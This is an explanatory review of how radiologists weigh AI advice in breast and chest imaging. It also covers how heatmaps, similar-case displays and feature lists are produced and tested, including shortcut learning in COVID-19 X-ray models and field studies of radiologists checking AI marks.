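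Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejections were correct. Eisemann and colleagues say they could reflect either sound judgement or missed cancers, and plan to investigate with two to three years of follow-up.

Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. These 20 recalls are probably the closest the record comes to proven correct overrides, because later tests confirmed the cancers. But some may not have been overrides. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the one who flagged the mammogram may never have seen the tag. Only about one in 95 recalls after a normal tag led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in seven of all recalls in the AI group.

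Figures from another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, suggest that radiologists may demand more of a warning when only the AI raises it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what happened after radiologists discussed the flagged mammograms together:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
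| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

The groups recalled women about a third as often when the flag came from the AI alone, yet those recalls were more than six times as likely to find cancer. The groups may have relied on the AI too little, but they presumably recalled the most suspicious of its cases, so the ones they dismissed would have yielded cancer less often, possibly far less often. The investigators planned to look for cancers that appeared later among the dismissed cases.

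### How radiologists weigh a bare probability

These records show what radiologists decided but not how they combined the AI's opinion with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper revised in November 2025. The radiologists read chest X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

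The predictions were bare probabilities, such as a 40% chance of an opacity in the lungs. Before starting, the radiologists read about the model's accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients. For each X-ray, they estimated the probability of an abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Some participants read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how individual judgements changed.

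The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The AI improved radiologists' judgements when it gave an abnormality a probability close to zero. It made their judgements worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range, or when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong.

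To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI evidence is a likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the AI's output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1. The radiologists had d = 0.87 but b = 0.26, so they gave the AI far too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

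Suppose a radiologist thinks that there is a 20% chance of an opacity, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's output is ten times more likely if an opacity is present. If the two opinions are independent, the correct final odds are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, or a probability of 71%. With the estimated weights, the final odds are only about 0.54, or 35%. (The example leaves out the constant in the fitted equation.)

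People can give an AI too little weight overall and still accept some of its mistakes, so this doesn't contradict the experiments in which wrong advice misled radiologists. The radiologist in the example still moved from 20% to 35%, and if the AI was wrong, that shift could be enough to cause an unnecessary test.

Automation neglect wastes good advice, but it can't by itself explain why the AI made some judgements worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if radiologists weighed their own opinion correctly and only underweighted the AI's, the full evidence would support any change they made to a decision. They attribute the harm to double counting, which they call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's opinion as separate evidence, even though the two opinions overlapped because both came from the same X-ray.

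When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although weighing the AI's number correctly would have lowered them. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and the AI gives a probability of 40%. Few patients have the abnormality, so 40% seems high and the radiologist becomes more suspicious. But the AI may have responded to the same shadow, and it would perhaps have given a much higher number if the shadow were real disease. In that case, the 40% should be reassuring.

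By this analysis, radiologists moved in the wrong direction in 21.5% of assessments, and the AI made them less accurate. In 24.7% they moved in the right direction but not far enough, and became considerably more accurate. In the remaining 53.8% they moved in the right direction but possibly too far, and became slightly less accurate. These gains and losses almost exactly cancel, which is why the AI had no average effect. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this model, though it fitted the data much better than the two alternatives they compared it with.

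An explanation might reduce the double counting. If a mark showed that the AI had responded to the shadow the radiologist had already noticed, the radiologist could treat its prediction as mostly repetition. A mark somewhere else would mean the prediction added new information. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists only probabilities, without explanations, so their experiment can't show whether radiologists would reason this way.

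### Dividing cases between radiologists and AI

Because radiologists misweigh the AI's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. The AI helped radiologists most when it predicted a probability below 20%, but even then it was more accurate alone than they were with its help. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. If they weighed its predictions correctly, seeing them could only help, and the AI would decide cases alone only to save time, when it was confident.

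The best way to divide cases between AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues calculated this for lung opacities, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If the cost is very high, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest costly errors would also save about $5 per case compared with having radiologists read everything unaided.

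When AI decides a case alone, no clinician can override it. Using German screening data, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, 56.7% of the total. The 20 cancers that radiologists found among those mammograms, out of 1,679 in the AI group, would have been missed. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything, and recalls would have fallen by 15.0%. A Spanish study of 31,301 women has since tried this in practice. Radiologists no longer had to read about two-thirds of the mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

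The calculations for chest X-rays assume that radiologists will keep giving the AI's predictions the wrong weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that training or experience might change that. They estimate that if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with the AI's help.

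## How explanations are produced and which errors each can reveal

If an AI reports only a probability of 40%, a clinician cannot tell whether it responded to a shadow in the lung, the edge of the heart or a letter on the film. Developers add explanations to supply that information, but an error that is obvious with one explanation technique can be invisible with another.

Some models have a structure that makes each prediction traceable. Post-hoc methods estimate what drove a finished model's output. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, many AI tools in radiology are complex black boxes, so the explanations clinicians see are mostly post-hoc.

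### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common ways to make a heatmap. It works on convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with many small pattern detectors. In the later layers, each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the detector has found its pattern. The network combines these maps into a score for each possible diagnosis. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work backwards from the score for one diagnosis:

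1. For every cell of every feature map, the software calculates a gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives map k a single weight: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))
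4. It stretches the resulting grid to the size of the scan and colours the high values.

Here y is the score for the diagnosis, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of map k, and Z is the number of cells in a map.

Suppose a network that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays has only two feature maps, each with four cells. Map 1 responds to hazy lung and map 2 responds to printed letters. The gradients for map 1 are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, so its weight, their average, is 0.2. The gradients for map 2 are 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, so its weight is 0.6.

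| Part of the X-ray | Map 1 (hazy lung) | Map 2 (letters) | Heatmap: 0.2 × map 1 + 0.6 × map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The heatmap is brightest at the top left, where the film has a letter, and only faint over the hazy lung at the bottom right. A radiologist who saw this would have good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

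If map 2 had a weight of −0.6 instead, the top left cell would come to −3.0, and the third step would set it to zero. The letter would now lower the score for pneumonia, perhaps enough to make the network miss the disease, but the heatmap would show nothing there. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to see only the regions that support the diagnosis.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image contributed to a score, but not how the network interpreted them. A bright patch over the irregular mass that the AI graded 3 instead of 4 would not reveal that the network had misclassified its edge as smooth. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes this worse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells for the whole image, too few to trace the edge of a small mass. They describe the same problem with a photograph of a cat, where the heatmap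 easily locates the cat but doesn't show why the network classifies it as a tiger cat.

A heatmap also cannot show a cancer that the network failed to detect. If no feature map responds to the lesion, every Aₖ is zero there, so the heatmap is zero there too.

Other techniques produce similar pictures by different calculations. The simplest covers part of the scan and records how much the score changes. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each region matters. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral reference image, gradually changes it into the patient's scan and adds up the gradients along the way.

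Because the calculations differ, one map might highlight a mass in the lung and another the edge of the film. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against picking whichever map fits their own impression, and suggests that they consult validation data and raise the discrepancy with the vendor.

### Boxes, similar cases and lists of features

Software can turn a heatmap into a box or an arrow. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes by keeping only the parts of the map above 15% of its maximum and framing the largest connected patch. An arrow can point to the brightest spot. Boxes and arrows are easier to read than a heatmap but discard information. If a network relied partly on a lung shadow and partly on a letter at the edge of the film, a box around the largest patch might show only the shadow.

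The boxes were often wrong as well. The method failed on 56.5% of a standard set of everyday photographs, including the 30.4% in which the network named the wrong object.

Other systems learn to output boxes directly. Such a box is part of the AI's advice, because it marks where the AI predicts the lesion is. A radiologist who sees that the box surrounds a normal vessel can recognize a false alarm. But the box does not show why the network flagged the vessel as abnormal, and the network may have used parts of the image outside the box.

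Showing clinicians similar cases can reveal how the model interpreted a lesion. The model converts a scan into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance. The software compares this list with those of stored cases and shows the clinician the closest matches, along with their diagnoses. Prototype models use this kind of comparison to make their predictions. In training, they learn typical image patches for each diagnosis, and they score a new scan by how closely its regions resemble those patches. If the AI has matched an irregular mass with smooth, benign ones, a radiologist can spot the error, which a heatmap would not have shown.

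These displays show which images the model treats as similar, but not how they are similar. Two mammograms might be close matches because they came from the same scanner. Some displays show typical examples of the diagnosis the AI suggests. Every patient with that diagnosis gets the same pictures, so the pictures cannot reveal what the model used on a particular scan.

Prototype models can also be hard to train. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) tried two of them, using default settings, on chest X-rays with 14 possible labels. One performed close to chance, and the other gave meaningful predictions for only a few labels.

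A counterfactual explanation shows the patient's own scan, altered so that the AI would give a different answer. For example, it might show how a mass would have to look for the AI to call it low-risk. If the only change needed were to remove a printed letter, it would be obvious that the AI had wrongly relied on the letter. But the altered scan normally comes from a second AI model, so it may be unrealistic.

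Feature lists show which facts moved a prediction and how much each one contributed. They suit models that use clinical data, such as age or laboratory results. A common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among team members. In effect, SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

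Suppose a model estimates a woman's chance of cancer as 10% with no information about her, 20% with only her age, 40% with only the shape of the mass, and 60% with both. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 15. Shape adds 30 or 40 points, an average of 35. The clinician sees +15 for age and +35 for shape, which together account for the rise from 10% to 60%.

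A list of the features a model used can expose a wrong input, such as another patient's age. If the features describe the image, the radiologist can compare them with the scan. For example, "smooth margin" listed for a mass with a visibly irregular edge would expose the wrong BI-RADS category. But a list can contain only features that somebody has defined, so it wouldn't reveal that a network relied on a letter printed on the image unless someone had included printed letters as a feature.

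Most image networks take in pixels and have no named features to list, but testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) can measure how sensitive their output is to a feature that researchers choose. Researchers collect images with and without the feature, such as spikes around the edge of a nodule, and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. They then count how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for cancer. The result covers many cases together, so it can't show why one patient received a particular score.

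Language models can also give reasons in sentences. A written rationale can mention a margin, a measurement or a change since the last scan, all of which a radiologist can check. However, the model generates the rationale the same way it generates any other text, and the reasoning it gives may not be what produced the diagnosis.

### How COVID-19 models learned the source of an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported AI that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models the same way to find out what the models had learned. Their X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites.

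With data like these, any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the disease perfectly. A model can therefore succeed by recognising the source instead of the disease, which researchers call shortcut learning.

The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. When DeGrave and colleagues trained models on the Spanish images instead, those models did poorly on the original images. Performance dropped in the same way when they used simpler networks, and when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

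Heatmaps suggested what the models were using. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the laterality marker, the small L or R that identifies the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the sources. The heatmaps also highlighted the image borders, the diaphragm, the shoulders, and arrows that appeared only on the published figures. The shoulders tended to be right at the top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones.

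To test whether these features drove the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold (13.85 on a logarithmic scale) for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect than the markers. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold.

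A heatmap centred on the letter R would alert almost any radiologist, but a highlighted diaphragm is harder to interpret because a radiologist could imagine a medical reason for it. Some shortcuts leave no bright spot. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast differed between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays. Such a difference affects the whole image and, as Wienholt and colleagues point out, tends to produce a fairly even map that does not reveal the cause.

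Testing a model at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model that relies on it will pass the test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. A year into the pandemic, reviewers found a lack of clinically usable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

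### Testing whether heatmaps reflect the model

The edited X-rays confirmed that the COVID-19 heatmaps were faithful on this point, meaning they reflected what drove the models' output. Clinicians have no such confirmation for the heatmap on their screen. They can judge whether it is plausible, for example by checking that it covers the lesion they would have chosen, but a plausible heatmap may have little to do with how the model produced its output.

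In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heatmap that depends on what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. They replaced the network's learned values with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmap after each layer. In a separate test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

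Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has learned nothing about the task. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it.

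Grad-CAM passed these tests, but passing shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. The map can still be inaccurate. Failure is not conclusive either, because it may depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time Guided Backpropagation passed.

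Other researchers compare heatmaps with radiologists' outlines. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues did this for ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. The brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the outline considerably less often than a point chosen by a radiologist did.

In February 2026, Wienholt and colleagues used the same X-rays to compare a newer network with Grad-CAM against their own model, MedicalPatchNet. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. The average includes nothing else, so a map of the 64 scores shows exactly how much each square contributed. The radiologist's figures come from Saporta and colleagues.

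| Finding | Radiologist | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (fluid or pus in the air spaces) | 51.0% | 51.6% | 48.2% |
| Fluid around the lung | 71.8% | 30.8% | 37.2% |
| Lung lesion | 85.0% | 21.6% | 56.4% |
| Enlarged heart | 97.2% | 37.6% | 26.9% |
| Average of all ten findings | 81.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% |

The figures for lung lesions are very uncertain because few of the X-rays showed one. MedicalPatchNet's advantage also depends on the measure. Grad-CAM did better when Wienholt and colleagues measured how well the whole highlighted area overlapped the outline and counted only the findings that the model had correctly detected. Making the predictions traceable barely reduced diagnostic accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, MedicalPatchNet scored 0.907 and the standard network 0.908 for these ten findings.

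These percentages measure plausibility, and Wienholt and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why this can mislead. If a network detected fractures purely from the R and L markers, a heatmap that always highlighted the marker would be perfectly faithful but score zero. A heatmap that highlighted bones at random would score higher, because it would sometimes hit the fracture. In a milder example, radiologists point to the whole of an enlarged heart, while a network may respond mainly to its edges, which is also reasonable. The gap in the table therefore probably overstates how unfaithful the heatmaps are.

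On one of the X-rays, the network wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around the lung). Grad-CAM, MedicalPatchNet and two other methods all highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A radiologist who saw any of these maps could have worked out why the AI was wrong.

Some tests measure faithfulness more directly by keeping only the highlighted parts of an image and recording how well the model's prediction holds up. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* did this with chest X-rays in 2024. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than a random selection of pixels (0.683). The random pixels' high score is a reason to doubt the measure, because it suggests that the measure may reward any map that spreads its selection over the whole image. The paper recommends caution with the measure partly because methods with more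 focused, convincing heatmaps scored poorly. That is a weaker reason on its own, since a test of faithfulness should ignore how convincing a heatmap looks.

In mammography, one benchmark found that Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the lesion only 41% of the time, and two related methods scored 30% and 35%. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review from May 2026, found 14 studies of explanations for mammograms. Five checked only whether the explanations looked sensible, seven measured their quality on the investigators' own data, and two used outside data. None tested whether the explanations affected readers or their work. Earlier radiology studies tested explanations less often. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* found that only one of 179 radiology studies that used explanations, from 2016 to early 2021, formally measured their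 quality.

If heatmaps often miss the lesion when the AI is right, a misplaced heatmap is only weak evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, and the heatmap looks misplaced on 45 of those 90 and on 8 of the 10 it gets wrong. Only 8 of the 53 misplaced heatmaps would then accompany an error, so seeing one would raise the chance of an error from 10% to about 15%.

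### Whether explanations of single cases give false reassurance

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to help clinicians make decisions about individual patients, because a heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not what it recognised there. Clinicians need to know what it recognised to judge whether the highlighted region is a good reason for the diagnosis. Without that information, they rely on intuition, usually assuming that the model recognised what a doctor would have. This reassures them without showing whether the advice is right.

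Ghassemi and colleagues see more value in explanations that cover many cases. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. The COVID-19 investigation was such an audit. DeGrave and colleagues could look through many heatmaps, compare the sources and edit the images, but a radiologist with one patient's scan can do none of this.

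Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) add in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that a post-hoc explanation does not change how the AI reaches its decisions, which still come from the black-box model. They call the result "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*), meaning people believe they understand the model better when they do not.

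The false-reassurance argument is weaker when a heatmap highlights a printed letter or a chest tube. A clinician can see that the letter R is not evidence of pneumonia without knowing how the model used it.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) largely accepts the argument for images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, we cannot know whether the AI recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same area. But the paper rejects the argument for health records, where each feature has a clear meaning. A doctor who learns that a prediction rests on a patient's weight and blood sugar can judge whether that makes sense. Clinicians can also report strange explanations, so checks on single cases can contribute to an audit.

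Cinà and colleagues also answer the objection that people misread explanations. They point out that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody takes this as a reason to give up significance tests, and they recommend better training. With training, radiologists could learn that a well-placed heatmap does not prove the advice correct. But they still couldn't tell what the model concluded about the highlighted spot, because that information isn't on the screen.

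Another response is to replace post-hoc explanations with models that people can follow from the start. *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that this is the most promising answer to opaque medical AI. MedicalPatchNet shows that such a model can be nearly as accurate as an opaque one, at least for common findings on chest X-rays. However, the objection by Ghassemi and colleagues still partly applies. The model's map shows how much each square of the image contributed, but the network that scores the squares is still a black box, so a misjudged lesion looks the same as it would on a post-hoc map. The model also can't combine signs from distant parts of the image, such as an enlarged heart and haze in both lungs.

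Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take the criticism further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper whose many authors include Ghassemi. They reason that if an explanation matched a black box completely, the model would no longer be a black box, so every post-hoc explanation must be unfaithful, or nobody can know whether it is faithful. This seems too strong. An incomplete explanation can still be accurate about one important point, and researchers can sometimes confirm that point by experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

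Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify an AI's output against established knowledge and real outcomes. This works well for evaluating a system as a whole. But a radiologist deciding about a biopsy does not yet know the outcome, and can check the AI's advice only against the scan, the patient's history and any reasons the AI provides.

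## How clinicians check a stated reason before acting

Radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI described their routine in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They look at the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and then return to the X-ray to compare. They look again if the AI marks something they didn't expect, and feel reassured if it agrees with them. "If it flags the same area which I'm concerned about, then we're done," said a radiologist with 18 years' experience.

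This routine works well when the radiologist and the AI disagree about where to look. It works less well when the AI points to the right place but draws the wrong conclusion, because nothing prompts the radiologist to check further. To check the reason itself, the radiologist takes six steps: they form a view, find the evidence the AI cites, judge whether it is there, judge whether it supports the conclusion, look for what the AI left out, and decide.

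### One mammogram, step by step

In the earlier example, the AI graded a small mass with irregular edges BI-RADS 3 instead of 4. It might also outline the mass and write that it chose this grade because the mass is oval, has a smooth margin and has not grown since last year.

The radiologist forms a view of the mass before reading the AI's reason, noticing an uneven edge and leaning towards a score of 4. This step fails if the AI's score of 3 is already on the screen and influences that first impression, or if the radiologist has no firm view to compare with the AI's. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, quote a breast radiologist who said "there are really a lot of cases I waffle on".

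To find the evidence for an AI's stated reason, the radiologist uses the AI's outline to locate the mass and opens last year's mammogram beside this year's, though last year's images might be at another hospital. Without the outline, a reason such as "smooth margin" could refer to any of several masses.

The radiologist checks whether the image shows what the explanation claims. The mass measures 8 mm in both years, so the claim that it has not grown is true. Most of the edge is smooth, but a short stretch is ragged in one of the two views, so the claim that the margin is smooth is false. A radiologist could miss the ragged stretch if other tissue overlaps it, or if reading the words "smooth margin" has primed them to see one.

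Clinicians judge whether a stated reason supports the conclusion. A mass that has not grown in a year is less worrying, but some cancers grow slowly. A reason like this can seem sufficient because it is true, and a trainee may not know how much weight to give it.

**Clinicians can check for information the AI left out.** The AI's reason mentions only the images, but the patient's record might contain a recent genetic test that shows a raised risk of breast cancer. Lebovitz and colleagues watched a radiologist recommend a biopsy because of such a test, although the abnormality itself looked fairly harmless. This step is easy to skip because nothing on the screen prompts clinicians to do it, and the explanation doesn't make it any quicker.

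The radiologist decides to grade the mass 4 and recommend a biopsy. Some radiologists might notice the ragged edge and still defer to the AI. Others might assume that a grade is wrong because the reason given for it is false. If the AI had graded the mass 4 because it had supposedly grown, the grade would be right despite the false reason.

### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Checking a stated reason takes time that the radiologist could spend reading the mammogram again without the AI. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer with less effort than working out the answer themselves.

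In the main example, a person has to say whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit, and the AI says yes. Without an explanation, the person can only check the answer by solving the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. The person can then accept correct answers quickly and solve only the mazes the AI got wrong. Together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

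Small changes to the task remove much of this advantage. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may exist, so the person still has to search for one. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit isn't enough, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Choosing a BI-RADS category is more like the three-exit puzzle, because reasons for a 3 do not show that the reasons for a 4 are weaker.

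Most explanations tested by researchers describe how the model reached its answer, for example by highlighting influential words. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations rarely help. The AI can be wrong for a believable reason, so nothing looks wrong to the person checking it. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who spots the flaw may then reject that answer or, at best, have to solve the problem from scratch. They accept that some flaws are obvious enough to be useful, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on an artefact outside the lung.

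Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. People with AI did better than either people or the AI alone in all five results where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation had the same effect. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Only one of the 29 results came from medicine.

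Their standard is also stricter than a test of error-catching needs to be, because an explanation could help radiologists catch many more of an AI's errors and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether it helps people verify the answer. If a language model points out a hairline fracture, the radiologist can see the fracture whether or not it influenced the model's output. This seems right when the evidence settles the question. When it doesn't, the radiologist has to decide how far to rely on the model's judgement, and an unfaithful explanation misleads them about the basis for that judgement.

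### Whether a check is worth the effort

People may not bother to check even when an explanation makes checking possible. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, often without being aware of it. Their account is verbal, but a simple inequality captures the main idea. Checking is worthwhile if

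q × d × V > c

Here q is the probability that the AI is wrong, d is the share of its errors that the check catches, V is the value of catching one, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of scans and a 30-second check catches half of its errors. The radiologist then spends an average of 20 minutes on checks for every error caught. If the AI is wrong on only 1% of scans, the average is 100 minutes. Finding a cancer is worth far more than 100 minutes, but the radiologist has to spend time checking every scan and may never learn which checks made a difference.

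Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time. In some groups it also showed its path, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

A highlighted path did not measurably change how often people accepted wrong answers on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, presumably because following them took so much effort. When the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

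These mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible break in the path. The experiments show that people will check when it is easy and worthwhile. They can't show how often a medical explanation makes it easy, which depends on what the AI is claiming:

| The AI's claim | Quickest check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| There is a nodule here on the CT scan | Scroll through nearby slices: a blood vessel continues, a nodule ends | Whether the nodule is cancer |
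| The nodule has not grown | Measure it on both scans | Whether it is harmless |
| The mass is BI-RADS 3 | Compare the listed features with the image | Whether other features matter more |
| The scan is normal | Search the whole scan | Whether the search missed something |
| The patient will probably develop cancer within five years | Confirm the inputs, such as age | Whether the prediction will come true |

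A radiologist can confirm the first two claims much faster than by reading the scan again, so Fok and Weld are too sweeping when they list medical applications among the tasks where explanations do not allow verification. The third claim can be checked this quickly only in part, and the last two hardly at all. This makes errors harder to catch, because whenever the AI misses a cancer, its output amounts to the claim that "the scan is normal."

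In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep specialists to find brief sleep disruptions in overnight recordings. One version of the AI only marked the events, while a transparent version also gave its confidence and showed which signals had contributed. When the specialists used the transparent version to review scoring they had already done, their median performance on individual events was about 30% better than with the unexplained marks, but they also took longer. The benchmark was the clinical standard that the AI had learned from, so agreeing with the AI would tend to raise a specialist's score. The confidence figures may also have helped more than seeing which signals had contributed.

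### Radiologists who probed the AI and radiologists who ignored it

Clinicians can start checking the first claim in the table from a mark on the scan, without a stated reason. Lebovitz and colleagues spent more than 500 hours over ten months with 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, studying how they used such marks and documenting over 1,000 diagnoses. One department used AI to find lung nodules on CT scans, another to find cancers on mammograms, and a third to estimate children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. None of the tools gave reasons. The radiologists formed an opinion before opening the AI's result, which differed from theirs in most cases.

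The lung radiologists investigated these disagreements by zooming in on the mark, scrolling back and forth through the surrounding tissue, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. One of them found that the AI had marked three spots he had not considered nodules. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the AI's results failed to load for another radiologist, she messaged and then phoned the technician before reluctantly finishing the report without the results.

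The breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. One radiologist could not see why the AI had marked some calcifications but not others that looked identical to her. They also disregarded the AI when it did not mark something that had worried them.

The radiologists assessing bone age were puzzled by AI estimates such as "11 years 8 months", because their reference book has one picture for each year of age. They rechecked the X-ray against the same pictures, found nothing new and rarely changed their minds. In one case, the AI estimated a boy's bone age at nearly 10, but the radiologist looked again and stayed with 8 or 9.

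Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three causes for the difference: whether the AI reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and what other tools they could use to investigate. The lung radiologists worried about overlooking nodules, for instance behind a rib, and the AI helped with that. CT also gave them many ways to examine a mark. The breast radiologists had more trouble deciding whether an abnormality was malignant than finding it, and a mark alone didn't help them decide. They also had more than 100 patients a day and less than three minutes for each. The bone-age radiologists had little doubt to begin with and only one image to examine.

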